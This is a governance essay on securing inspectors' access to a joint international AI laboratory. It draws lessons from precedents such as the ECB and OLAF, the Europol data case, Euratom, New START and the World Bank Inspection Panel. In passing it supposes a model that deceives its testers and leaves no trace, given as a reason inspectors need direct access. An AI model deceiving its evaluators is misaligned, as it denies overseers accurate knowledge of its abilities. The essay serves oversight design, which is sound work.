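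Three weeks later, the European Central Bank insisted in *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003) that it had always agreed on the need to fight fraud. Agence Europe's *European Central Bank accepts it will have to let OLAF carry out* (2003) reported that the bank acknowledged that the regulation applied to it.

A laboratory's director could make a similar argument. The founding treaty might provide that the director takes no instructions from any government on scientific matters, to stop one member from steering the research. If a council regulation then gave the safety body access to training logs, the director could object that inspectors whom governments had helped choose were interfering with that independence. The objection should fail on the reasoning in the ECB case, because an inspector who reads a log does not tell anyone what to train. A power to stop a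 training run would be much closer to an instruction. Drafters who want to give the safety body that power should put it in the treaty, where the director's independence cannot outrank it.

Some treaty rights would override access granted by a regulation. If the treaty required a member's consent before anyone could read data the member had supplied, a council regulation could not remove that requirement. The director would also have a good case against an inspection that took so much computing time that the laboratory could not carry out a task the treaty assigned to it. The case would be stronger still if inspectors took orders from a government that the independence clause was meant to keep out. OLAF's guarantees of independence helped it in court, so a safety body that is independent of governments will be better able to overcome a director's claim of independence.

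If the access right were in the treaty, it would have the same rank as the provision it conflicts with. A judge would then have to reconcile the two, and the access right would not automatically take priority. Drafters can settle this with a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other article", followed by a short list of exceptions.

### Which overseers can go to court

OLAF had an advantage because the Commission brought the case against the ECB. Under EU law, the Commission can challenge another institution's act without showing that the act affects it. EU overseers differ widely in their standing, or right to bring a case.

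Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out who can challenge an EU act in court. Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any act that the court has power to review. The Court of Auditors, which examines the EU's accounts, can sue to protect the powers that the treaties give it. For example, it could ask the judges to annul a law that closed certain accounts to it. Nearly everyone else must show that an act directly concerns them, and usually that it concerns them individually.

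The European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU bodies handle personal data, tried to do what the auditors can do. On 3 January 2022, after an inquiry it had opened on its own initiative, the Supervisor's office found that Europol, the EU's police agency, had broken the rules on personal data. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that Europol had stored large amounts of data without establishing which categories of people it concerned. The Supervisor ordered Europol to categorise the data or erase it. Within months, EU lawmakers amended the Europol regulation, adding transitional rules that let the agency keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions.

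The Supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the new rules. According to eucrim, a publication on European criminal law, the Supervisor argued that they legalised Europol's conduct retroactively and in practice cancelled the January decision. In September 2023 the court dismissed Case T-578/22 as inadmissible, without ruling on that argument, because the rules did not directly affect the Supervisor's own legal situation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor*, 2023).

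Riehle reports in *AG* that the Supervisor appealed, relying partly on a 1990 judgment. In that case, the court let the European Parliament sue to defend its prerogatives, although the treaty then gave it no such right. MLex's *EU data watchdog's appeal on its powers should be admissible* (2025) reports that the Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, recommended setting aside the dismissal.

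The court decided otherwise in a judgment that the CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre, dates to 17 November 2026. It ruled that the Supervisor must meet the direct-concern test and had failed it. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, attributes the outcome to the Supervisor not being a "constitutional organ". The court did not decide whether the amended regulation was lawful.

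The Supervisor can still inspect Europol and issue new orders, so Alexandersson, a critic of the ruling, goes too far in thinking it makes the office meaningless. The judges reasoned that the office had formally lost none of its powers, and lawmakers must be able to change a law even when an overseer has just enforced it. Alexandersson objects more convincingly that the Supervisor's main complaint was that the amendment had deprived an earlier decision of its effect, not that the office had lost powers.

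An AI laboratory could easily have the same dispute. The safety body orders a team to hand over the checkpoints from a training run within 30 days. On day 20, the council adopts a regulation that exempts checkpoints saved before a certain date, including those from this run. The safety body's powers are unchanged, but it will not see those checkpoints. If the treaty grants access to every model, the regulation is probably invalid, but under the reasoning in the Europol case, the safety body could not challenge it in court.

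The drafters can prevent this by writing the safety body's standing to sue into the treaty. The auditors' formula is a reasonable model, because it would let the body defend its access without letting it litigate over general research policy. But a clause that protects only the body's "prerogatives" may be too narrow, since a court could again find that the body had not formally lost any power. A better clause would let the body challenge any act of the council or director that limits its access or makes one of its decisions ineffective.

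Each member state should have standing to sue as well. An outvoted government may have the money and motive to sue when the head of the safety body would rather avoid a dispute with the council. Member states should not be the only parties with standing, though, because they may all want less inspection at the same time.

### An order within three days

Even the overseers who won in court, or might have won, had to wait a long time for an answer.

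| Dispute | Who took it to court | Time to a final ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime Safety Committee | The Assembly whose vote was in question | 14 months | Treaty wording prevailed |
| UN peacekeeping costs | The General Assembly | 7 months | The Assembly's reading prevailed |
| ECB and OLAF | The European Commission | 42 months | Investigators gained access |
| Europol's data | The Data Protection Supervisor | About 4 years | No ruling on the new rules |

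Euratom has a much faster procedure for its inspectors. Under Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, if someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce it. The President has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission may issue a written order itself and then submit it to the President without delay for approval. The national authorities must then get the inspectors into the places named in the order.

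If an operator breaks the rules, the treaty also lets the Commission issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal to the court suspends these penalties unless the judges order immediate enforcement. A laboratory's treaty could adapt the penalty of removing material by letting a judge take computing time away from a team that keeps its logs closed.

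Three days would be fast enough for most training runs, which last for weeks or months. An AI laboratory would still need a tribunal that can act that quickly, and the existing ones all have drawbacks.

The International Court of Justice has the authority to interpret an access clause, but its procedures are poorly suited to access disputes. Only states can be parties to its binding cases, so the safety body could not bring one. Its advisory opinions do not bind the organisation that asks for them, and the two discussed above took 7 and 14 months. The Court could still give a useful ruling on a question that will recur for years, such as whether "records" includes chat messages.

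The EU's Court of Justice would suit a laboratory that the EU founded under its own law, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose. When a nuclear inspection is opposed, the Court's President already has to decide within three days whether to order it. The United States and China would probably not let an EU judge order inspectors into a laboratory they had helped fund.

A court in the host country could act within days and would have police to enforce its orders, but joint organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The founding treaty could waive that immunity for access orders alone, though other members might still object to a judge from one country deciding who sees the weights of a model they all own.

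That leaves a tribunal of the laboratory's own, which is probably the best choice. The UN General Assembly set a precedent when it created the Administrative Tribunal to hear disputes with staff. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the tribunal's awards bound the UN, and the judges in *Certain Expenses* repeated that the Assembly "has no alternative but to honour these engagements". An organ can therefore create a tribunal that binds it. The laboratory's treaty would have to create the tribunal, because a council that created it by regulation could also abolish it by regulation.

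The tribunal could be small, with three judges taking turns on call so that one could always rule alone within three days. Someone outside the laboratory, such as the President of the International Court of Justice, could appoint them for a single long term. They would need security clearances before the laboratory opened, because waiting nine months for permission to read a file would make it impossible to rule within three days.

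The laboratory would have no police to carry out a judge's order, but it might not need them, because most access to a model is controlled through accounts and passwords. The judge could address the order to the engineers who run the computing cluster, and the treaty could oblige them to obey it and protect them from dismissal for doing so. A director who wanted to resist the order would then have to persuade several people to break the law.

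Euratom's emergency power is harder to transfer. If the safety body could order access before asking the judge, a mistaken order might irreversibly expose a secret. But a team might delete the logs if the body had to wait for a ruling. The drafters could let the emergency order require only preservation. Engineers would have to copy the logs and checkpoints at once and lock the copies away, and inspectors could open them only after the judge had approved access.

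## How can access end without a vote to repeal it?

Once an access right has a sunset clause, members who want less inspection can end it by withholding their agreement when it comes up for renewal, without having to win a vote to repeal it. In the council of twelve, this changes how many members are needed to end access.

| Votes the council needs to act | Members it takes to repeal a permanent right | Members who can end an expiring right by not renewing it |
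|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 5 |
| All twelve | 12 | 1 |

A high voting threshold makes a permanent access right harder to repeal, but it also makes an expiring right harder to renew. The risk of losing an expiring right accumulates with each renewal. A right with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals.

An access right with no end date can still stop working if the treaty it depends on expires, the safety body's mandate runs out, or an agreement on practical details lapses. A member state can also leave, ending inspectors' access to its territory.

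### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). It had a ten-year term and could be extended only once, by up to five years. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed on the extension on 3 February 2021, shortly before the deadline (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). After that, only a new agreement could have preserved the inspection rights. In late September 2026, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

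Inspectors under the New START treaty lost their access long before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and in February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in them. Both sides had good reason to accept the pause, but it became permanent because restarting inspections required both to cooperate. An AI laboratory might likewise lock everyone out of its computing cluster after a security breach. The laboratory's founding treaty could give any such suspension an end date, after which the safety body's access resumes without a new decision.

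In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to admit American inspectors, according to RANE's *Implications of the Last Major U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Agreement's Expiration* (2026). Trump did not take up the offer. Each government could have kept to the limits on its own, but neither could inspect the other's forces unless the other admitted its inspectors. An informal promise to carry on as before is therefore a poor substitute for an expired access right.

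### Thirteen years of missile inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty. The ban had no end date, but Article XI allowed each side to inspect the other's missile bases and support sites for only thirteen years, and the quota of inspections fell over that period (Reagan Library, 1987).

| Period after entry into force | Inspections a year for each side |
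|---|---|
| First three years | 20 |
| Next five years | 15 |
| Last five years | 10 |

Each side could therefore make up to 185 of these inspections in total. For the same thirteen years, each could also keep a continuous watch on the gates of one missile plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. That right lapsed early if, after the second year, neither side assembled a certain type of missile for twelve months in a row, and it revived if assembly started again.

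Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's missile ban continued without them until the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Continuing the same inspections might not have prevented this, because the inspection quotas covered bases and support sites, including closed ones, but not every place where someone could develop a new missile.

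A falling inspection quota suited a treaty under which the two sides destroyed their missiles, since inspectors had fewer missiles to count each year. A laboratory's models would become more capable each year, so the same schedule would reduce access as the need for it grew. A sunset clause triggered by an event would also be risky. If monitoring lapsed after twelve months without a training run, a laboratory could end monitoring by switching to models that learn continuously rather than in separate training runs.

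### Vetoes in the Security Council

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed three attempts to renew its mandate, which was due to expire on 17 November 2017. In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that reported on violations of UN sanctions against North Korea.

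| Vote | Proposed renewal | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Syria mechanism | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November 2017 | Syria mechanism, one year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November 2017 | Syria mechanism, 30 days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |
| 28 March 2024 | North Korea panel, to April 2025 | 13 | Russia | China |

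A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the Syrian mandate had been permanent, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed its repeal. Because it had an expiry date, Russia was able to end it by vetoing its renewal.

The October vote, reported in the UN's *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, took place before the team had finished its report on a major sarin attack. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* says Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the results. The report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. In November Russia blocked a one-year renewal, the tenth time it had stopped Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.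 A rival text backed by Russia got four votes. A one-month extension failed the next day, according to CGTN's *UN fails to adopt resolution on Syrian chemical weapons inquiry*.

The experts on North Korea also made findings that a permanent member might not have wanted. Five governments, including the United States and South Korea, accused Russia of ending the panel to hide its purchases of North Korean arms. Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date. Whichever account is right, a safety body with a renewal date would have a similar problem, because it would be reporting on governments whose votes it needed to stay in existence.

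Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the concessions the panel's supporters had made to save it. China wanted to abolish the panel's midterm report and let the Council's sanctions committee approve reports before the Council received them. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them. The United States, which drafted the resolution, left these proposals out. But it agreed to keep the midterm report confidential, to have the committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and to mention a possible review of the sanctions. It also weakened a paragraph on reports about individual violations, such as missile launches.

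If Russia had accepted this text, the panel would have survived with less to publish. Renewing a mandate can therefore narrow an overseer's work. A government that does not want to be blamed for ending inspection can ask for small cuts to it at each renewal deadline.

The UN sanctions on North Korea had no end date, and states still had to apply them after the mandate of the panel monitoring them ended on 30 April 2024 (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). A laboratory's founders could create the same gap by accident. Their treaty might give "the safety body" access to every model, while the council creates that body by a regulation with a five-year term. If the regulation lapsed, the treaty right would remain in force but nobody could use it. The treaty should therefore create the safety body as well as its rights.

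### A fallback for the EU's auditors

The EU's treaties protect auditors' access to information if a working agreement lapses. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, manages some of the EU's own money. Under Article 287(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an agreement between the Court of Auditors, the bank and the European Commission governs the auditors' access to the bank's information about that money. Without an agreement, the auditors still have access to the information they need for the audit.

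The bank therefore cannot shut the auditors out by refusing to renew the agreement. If it refused, it would also lose any procedures it had negotiated for its own convenience. The auditors' fallback access covers only the EU money that the bank manages.

An AI laboratory could use the same device for the access plans its safety body draws up for each large model. If a plan lapsed, the inspectors would have the same access as the engineers who trained the model. That would give management a reason to agree on a new plan promptly, especially if it wanted to keep the old plan's secrecy rules.

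### What a sunset can buy

A sunset clause can make access acceptable to governments that would refuse to grant it permanently. Russia voted for the Syria mechanism in 2015 but probably would not have accepted a permanent investigator of its ally. The end date may therefore have given the Council two years of findings that it could not otherwise have had. The North Korea panel, created in 2009, lasted about fifteen years on renewable mandates. A government that distrusts inspectors might accept a five-year trial of inspections in an AI laboratory but refuse a permanent right of access.

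Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a time limit for a whole treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. None of the eight arms-control and environmental arrangements Finke surveyed set conditions for deciding that its goals had been met and its restrictions could end. Under Finke's proposal, the parties would set up a new organisation at the start to propose these conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. The agreement would end after five years. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could agree to extend it by two years or terminate it.

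A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke gives it a low score for accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand, and the deadline would give lobbyists a date to work towards. An expiring access right has the same weakness, because a director who expects it to lapse in March can schedule the most sensitive training run for April.

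Finke's proposal also puts the burden on those who want restrictions to continue. A party that wants them to end can reject the conditions and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seems too unlikely. This would weaken a single party's veto. However, the proposal is for limits on training, and the parties could make inspection rights outlast those limits.

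Expiry dates also force a review and give the council a chance to correct mistakes. Suppose the treaty lets inspectors keep copies of model weights on their own servers, and those servers turn out to be easy to break into. If the clause were permanent, one member could block the correction. With an expiry date, the faulty provision lapses even if a member objects, but so does the rest of the clause, including the useful parts.

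The drafters could get much of this benefit by applying the sunset clause to the limits on access instead. The treaty might grant permanent access to every model but exempt one member state's classified training data for three years. Supporters of the exemption would have to win a vote to keep it, and if the council deadlocked, the exemption would end and inspectors would gain access to the data. This might satisfy a government that needs time to prepare for inspection, but not one that wants its secrets protected indefinitely.

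### Reviews that do not end the right

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, with a conference of all parties after three years and every three years after that. They think even this interval might be too long for AI. The conference would assess how the agreement was working, but the agreement would continue even if the governments reached no conclusion.

Such a review could easily achieve nothing. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years and have never amended the treaty, although Scher and colleagues credit those conferences with adapting it by consensus. A review that achieves nothing does little harm to an access right, because the inspectors keep the access they already have. A more serious objection is that a sceptical government loses its leverage after the founding and may therefore demand more limits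 at the start.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Immediate expiry was not an option. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A laboratory's treaty could likewise let a majority choose the length of each extension, and keep the access right in force if no majority formed.

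### Intelsat's interim treaty

Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project would be interim. Its members would make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI. The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline.

Intelsat is the model for this. Its founders signed an interim agreement in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States got a quick deal on favourable terms in return for promising to renegotiate later. The US share of the votes started at 60.1 per cent and could not fall below 50.5 per cent while the interim terms applied.

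In 1964, negotiators agreed that the parties would seek to have a permanent arrangement for the global satellite system in force by 1 January 1970, but that the interim agreement would remain in effect until a replacement was in force, however long that took, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The first conference opened in February 1969, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new arrangements took effect in February 1973. The system's rules therefore never lapsed, even though the replacement was three years late.

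Extending the interim terms benefits whoever prefers them to the final ones. The final agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, so the United States kept its majority for as long as they were delayed. Under Forethought's draft, the United States would similarly keep its majority while talks continued. An extension would also prolong any gap in the interim text, including the draft's lack of an internal safety body.

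If the founders wrote strong access rights into the interim treaty, keeping it in force until members agreed on a replacement would protect those rights at a dangerous time. The talks on definitive arrangements might begin just after the project had built AGI, when members would have the most to hide from rivals and perhaps from each other. If the interim treaty expired before those talks succeeded, a member that wanted less inspection could get it by letting them fail.

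The Intelsat agreement also required the permanent arrangements that replaced it to protect the signatories' investments and let all parties contribute to general policy. An interim AI treaty could likewise require its replacement to give the safety body at least as much access. The members could still drop that requirement if they all agreed, but a majority could not easily claim that the others had promised to accept a replacement that gave the body less access.

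### Thirty days for urgent changes

Scher and colleagues propose a much shorter sunset to restrain the Director-General, who would head their technical body. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing thresholds for training runs, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the Council.

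Suppose a new method makes runs of 10^21 operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21. Inspectors can see the smaller runs for thirty days, but they lose that access on day 31 unless both governments approve the change.

Some limit is reasonable, because otherwise one official could rewrite much of the agreement by declaring emergencies. The limit also helps inspectors if a Director-General raises the threshold and exempts runs that they used to see. The drafters could reduce the harm from a lapse by letting inspectors follow any run that began during the thirty days until that run ends. The inspectors would then at least learn whether the emergency was real.

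### When a member state leaves

A state can withdraw from a treaty even if the treaty never expires. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. As Finke notes, many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. Neither these objections nor UN sanctions have made North Korea give up its weapons programme.

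Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, cooperate with inspectors to certify that it could not develop dangerous AI after withdrawing, and hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other parties could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

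Most of the duties fall due during the notice period, while the state is still a party. This is more realistic than a promise to admit inspectors for years after leaving, though a government determined to race ahead would probably refuse to give up its chips too. Intelsat's interim agreement imposed a simpler obligation: a government could leave after three months, but its investor still had to pay what it owed and a share of future costs from existing contracts. A laboratory could secure such a debt with a deposit, but continued access depends on the cooperation of a government that has just left.

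The effect of a member's withdrawal from a joint laboratory depends largely on where the computers are. If the servers are in another country, the safety body can still examine the models on them. If the host country leaves, it may keep the building, the chips and any weights stored there. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's computing power in the United States, so an American withdrawal could cut inspectors off from a large part of the work.

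The safety body would need copies of the logs and checkpoints in a second country before any government gave notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that parties could respond if an outsider started to catch up. That should also be long enough for inspectors to examine the current model, even with the slower white-box methods. But the inspectors would need access from the first day, and the treaty could oblige the departing host to keep their accounts open until the period ends.

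## How can a council or director narrow access through procedure or budget?

The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which examines complaints about projects the Bank finances, has had the same right of access for 33 years. The resolution that created the Panel gave its three members "access to all staff who may contribute information and to all pertinent Bank records" (World Bank, 1993), and the current resolution uses the same wording (World Bank, 2025). Meanwhile, the Bank's Board, the equivalent of a laboratory's council, has revised the Panel's terms four times. The revisions changed who may complain, what must happen before an investigation starts and the waiting times, which together determine how often the Panel can use its right of access.

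A council or director could narrow a safety body's access by adding conditions to a right without changing its text. They could also give the body too few staff and chips to use that right.

### Conditions on access

Many conditions on access are harmless, such as a rule that inspectors sign in at the data centre. A useful test is whether an inspector who follows the rule always gets in while the evidence still matters. If somebody can refuse her, or delay her until the training run is over, the rule takes away part of the right instead of only regulating access.

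| Condition | A version that regulates access | A version that cuts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The security office checks each inspector's identity once | The director must agree to each inspection |
| Notice | Inspectors give two hours' notice so that staff can set up a terminal | Inspectors give ten days' notice of a run that lasts nine |
| Eligibility test | Inspectors name the model they want to see | Inspectors must first show that the model is probably dangerous |
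| Limits on interviews | An engineer may finish her shift before the interview | Only team leaders may speak to inspectors |
| Routing through management | Management gets a copy of each request | Management collects the files and chooses which to pass on |

Eligibility tests deserve the most suspicion because they look like ordinary paperwork. If inspectors must show that a model is dangerous before they can read its logs, they may be refused the evidence they need to pass the test. Complainants to the World Bank's Inspection Panel also face a demanding test, since they must show that a failure by the Bank has harmed them or threatens to. But people whose village is about to be flooded by a reservoir can see the harm for themselves, while a model that deceives its testers may leave no trace outside the laboratory.

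When management collects the files, the safety body cannot tell whether they are complete. The Panel has a mild form of this problem because it must consult the Bank's own lawyers on questions about the Bank's rights and obligations, and those lawyers represent the institution it is inspecting. However, the Panel decides independently of management's views whether a complaint is eligible.

Procedural steps that are each reasonable can together cause an unreasonable delay. Under the Panel's current terms, management has 21 business days to answer a complaint, and the Panel then has another 21 to recommend whether to investigate. If the Board authorises an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government have up to 30 more to decide whether to try mediation. These steps can take 72 business days, or more than fourteen weeks, not counting the Board's own time. Mediation can take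 a further year, or eighteen months if both sides agree to extend it. A complaint about a dam can still be investigated after that wait, but an AI laboratory would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Four revisions of the Panel's terms

Creating the World Bank Inspection Panel required concessions to the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member countries on the Board. According to the Panel's 25th-anniversary history, it grew out of a scandal over Bank-funded dam and canal projects on India's Narmada River that involved resettling more than 120,000 people. Some directors feared a flood of complaints, so the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, proposed "precise procedural requirements". After one director warned about frivolous requests, the drafters required at least two complainants. At another's suggestion, they dropped the word "independent" from the Panel's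 title.

The 1993 resolution that created the World Bank's Inspection Panel let people complain only before the Bank closed the loan or paid out 95 per cent of it. The Bank's Board decided whether each investigation went ahead, and the Panel needed a country's consent to inspect anything there.

| Revision | Main changes that helped the Panel | Main changes that limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Any two people with a common concern can complain, and the Panel can make a preliminary assessment | The Panel cannot inspect any procurement decision or review the Bank's general practice |
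| 1999 | The Board promises to approve the investigations that the Panel recommends | The Panel can do less preliminary inspection and must use a narrower test of harm |
| 2020 | For new projects, people can complain until 15 months after the loan closes | Investigations wait for mediation, and a settlement ends the case |
| 2025 | The Panel no longer belongs to a mechanism with someone else at its head | None in the rules on access, complaints or budget |

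The original resolution required a review after two years, which led to the 1996 changes. In the World Bank's *Review of the Resolution Establishing the Inspection Panel* (1996), the Board let the Panel spend about eight weeks on a preliminary assessment when that might settle a complaint without a full investigation. It also confirmed that projects still under consideration were open to complaint. But the Board kept the power to interpret the resolution and authorise each inspection.

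The Board gave up much of that second power in 1999. Bretton Woods Project's *Board approves Inspection Panel changes* (1999) describes a compromise between Northern directors, who wanted the Panel to hold Bank staff to account, and Southern directors, who felt it infringed their sovereignty. The Board promised to approve investigations the Panel recommended, and in return the Panel accepted limits on its preliminary inspections. Critics such as the Center for International Environmental Law objected that the process remained political because the Board still had to ratify each recommendation.

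The promise was still useful, though that objection has some force. As the World Bank (2020) restated it, the Board authorises an investigation without judging the merits of the complaint, and may discuss only six technical criteria, such as whether there are at least two complainants. A council that accepted the same limits could no longer block an inspection just because the subject was embarrassing.

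The Panel lost more through the new test of harm. It must compare people's situation with what it would have been without the project, and it may not count unfulfilled expectations as harm. If the Bank promises a village a clinic and never builds it, the Panel cannot treat the missing clinic as harm. An AI laboratory could adopt a similar baseline by letting inspectors examine a model only if it seemed more dangerous than those already on the market. Each time a rival released a more dangerous model, the inspectors would lose access to more of the laboratory's work.

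The 2020 revision took much longer to agree. The Board had approved some smaller changes in October 2018, including formal recognition that the Panel may give advice, according to the World Bank's *Report and Recommendations on the Inspection Panel's Toolkit Review*. The hardest question was whether the Panel should monitor the action plans that management commits to after a critical report. Devex's *Fears grow World Bank board could compromise on accountability reforms* reported that borrowing countries, especially India, strongly opposed automatic monitoring. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* reported the eventual deal. The Panel can now check some of a plan's actions, but only if the Board agrees in that case.

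Mediation is the hardest of the 2020 changes to judge. It can help complainants, who may care more about a new house than about a finding that the Bank broke its rules. Both sides must agree to it, and either can withdraw. But if they sign a settlement, the Panel closes the case without establishing whether the Bank followed its policies. If mediation fails, the Panel cannot use information disclosed only during mediation.

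In a laboratory, the same rule would let management settle a safety complaint privately. Suppose an engineer reports that her team skipped a test for dangerous abilities, and management settles the complaint by moving her to a job she prefers. The untested model would still be running, so a settlement with a member of staff should never end an inspection.

None of the revisions removed the Panel's most serious limit. According to Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, the Panel cannot start an investigation on its own initiative and must wait for a complaint or a request from the Board's side. A safety body with that limit would depend on engineers to complain about their own projects. It would gain more from the right to start inspections unprompted than from any improvement in the deadlines.

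### Suspended cases in 2026

On 8 June 2026 the Boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the Panel with its mediation service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The CAO does the Panel's job for the group's private-sector business, most of which belongs to the International Finance Corporation (IFC). The World Bank (2026) announced that a principle of "non-regression" would guide the new mechanism's policy. In the meantime, the existing bodies would keep their mandates, and the merger would not affect any active or pending case.

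The Boards approved the merger before anyone had written that policy. In the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the campaign group Urgewald complains that the public saw the final report behind the decision only after the vote. He adds that the staff of the three bodies, who knew most about what inspection requires, had far too marginal a role.

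On 24 June 2026, sixteen days after the vote, the IFC's Board overruled the CAO in a case about small loans in Cambodia. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026), from a network of investigative journalists, traces the dispute to 2022, when the CAO began looking into six lenders that the IFC had backed. In 2023 IFC management tried to stop the investigation, arguing that it fell outside the CAO's mandate, then withdrew the objection. The CAO's report, which reached the Board in October 2025, found that the IFC had not followed its own environmental and social policies and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Management replied that those policies did not apply to microfinance. The Board agreed with management, and the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the next day.

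The Board then told the CAO to suspend its other cases of this type and take no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's *IFC Board Decision on CAO Cases Relating to Financial Consumer Protection* (2026) reproduces the decision, which sets no end date for the suspension. ICIJ counted eleven suspended cases, while the CAO's notice lists ten.

Somebody has to decide what a policy covers, and the Board has a reasonable claim to do so for policies it approved. It also ordered help for the 18 complainants, under a special plan that the CAO will monitor. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls the decision a coup, which is stronger than the facts warrant. The timing is still hard to defend, because the Board settled the question after an adverse finding and froze the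 remaining cases before holding the discussion meant to justify the freeze.

The decision does not limit which records the CAO's investigators may read or whom they may interview, but they have no open cases on this subject in which to use those powers. The promise made at the merger would not have prevented the decision, because it covered only the effects of the merger. A laboratory's council could similarly "pause" all inspections of AI agents pending a policy review and then never finish the review.

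Management can also slow an inspection without any rule. ICIJ describes a law firm's review of how the IFC had dealt with a CAO investigation into a chain of private schools in Africa. The firm found no intent to obstruct, but concluded that the IFC could have cooperated in a "more timely, efficient, and rigorous manner". Such delay is hard to punish because management can give a separate reason for each late file, but a fixed deadline at least makes it easy to prove that a file was late.

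### The duty to follow one's own rules

A public body must generally follow its own rules until it changes them, even if it was free not to adopt them. Lawyers sometimes call this principle *patere legem quam ipse fecisti*, roughly "put up with the law you made yourself".

During the Watergate scandal, a regulation issued by the US Attorney General gave a special prosecutor the power to demand evidence from the White House, including President Nixon's tapes. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that the Attorney General could in theory revoke the regulation. But he had not done so, and while it was in force it bound the executive branch, including the President.

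Suppose a laboratory's director has issued a directive that gives inspectors a login before every training run. If the director then tells the team to leave the inspectors out of a politically sensitive run, that instruction breaks the directive. To exclude them lawfully, the director must first withdraw or amend the directive, and the staff, the safety body and probably some of the council will notice.

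A rule in a management directive offers modest protection if the director can change the directive in an afternoon. Putting the rule in a council regulation makes the protection much stronger, because a director who wants an exception then has to ask the council and give a reason.

The council, by contrast, can usually amend the rule with the same vote it would need to approve an exception. If seven of twelve members want to keep inspectors away from one model, they can adopt a regulation for that model without breaking any of the council's own rules. The duty still stops a chair or a small committee from making exceptions informally, and it matters a lot if amendments need more votes or longer notice than ordinary decisions.

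A council can also attach conditions to its promises that let it withdraw them later. The Inspection Panel's Board undertakes to authorise the investigations that the Panel recommends, but in the same resolution it assumes that everyone will act in good faith and that borrowing countries will agree to visits. If those assumptions prove wrong, the Board "will revisit the above conclusions". The Board also has the authority to interpret the resolution, so it could withdraw its undertaking and argue that it was following its own rules.

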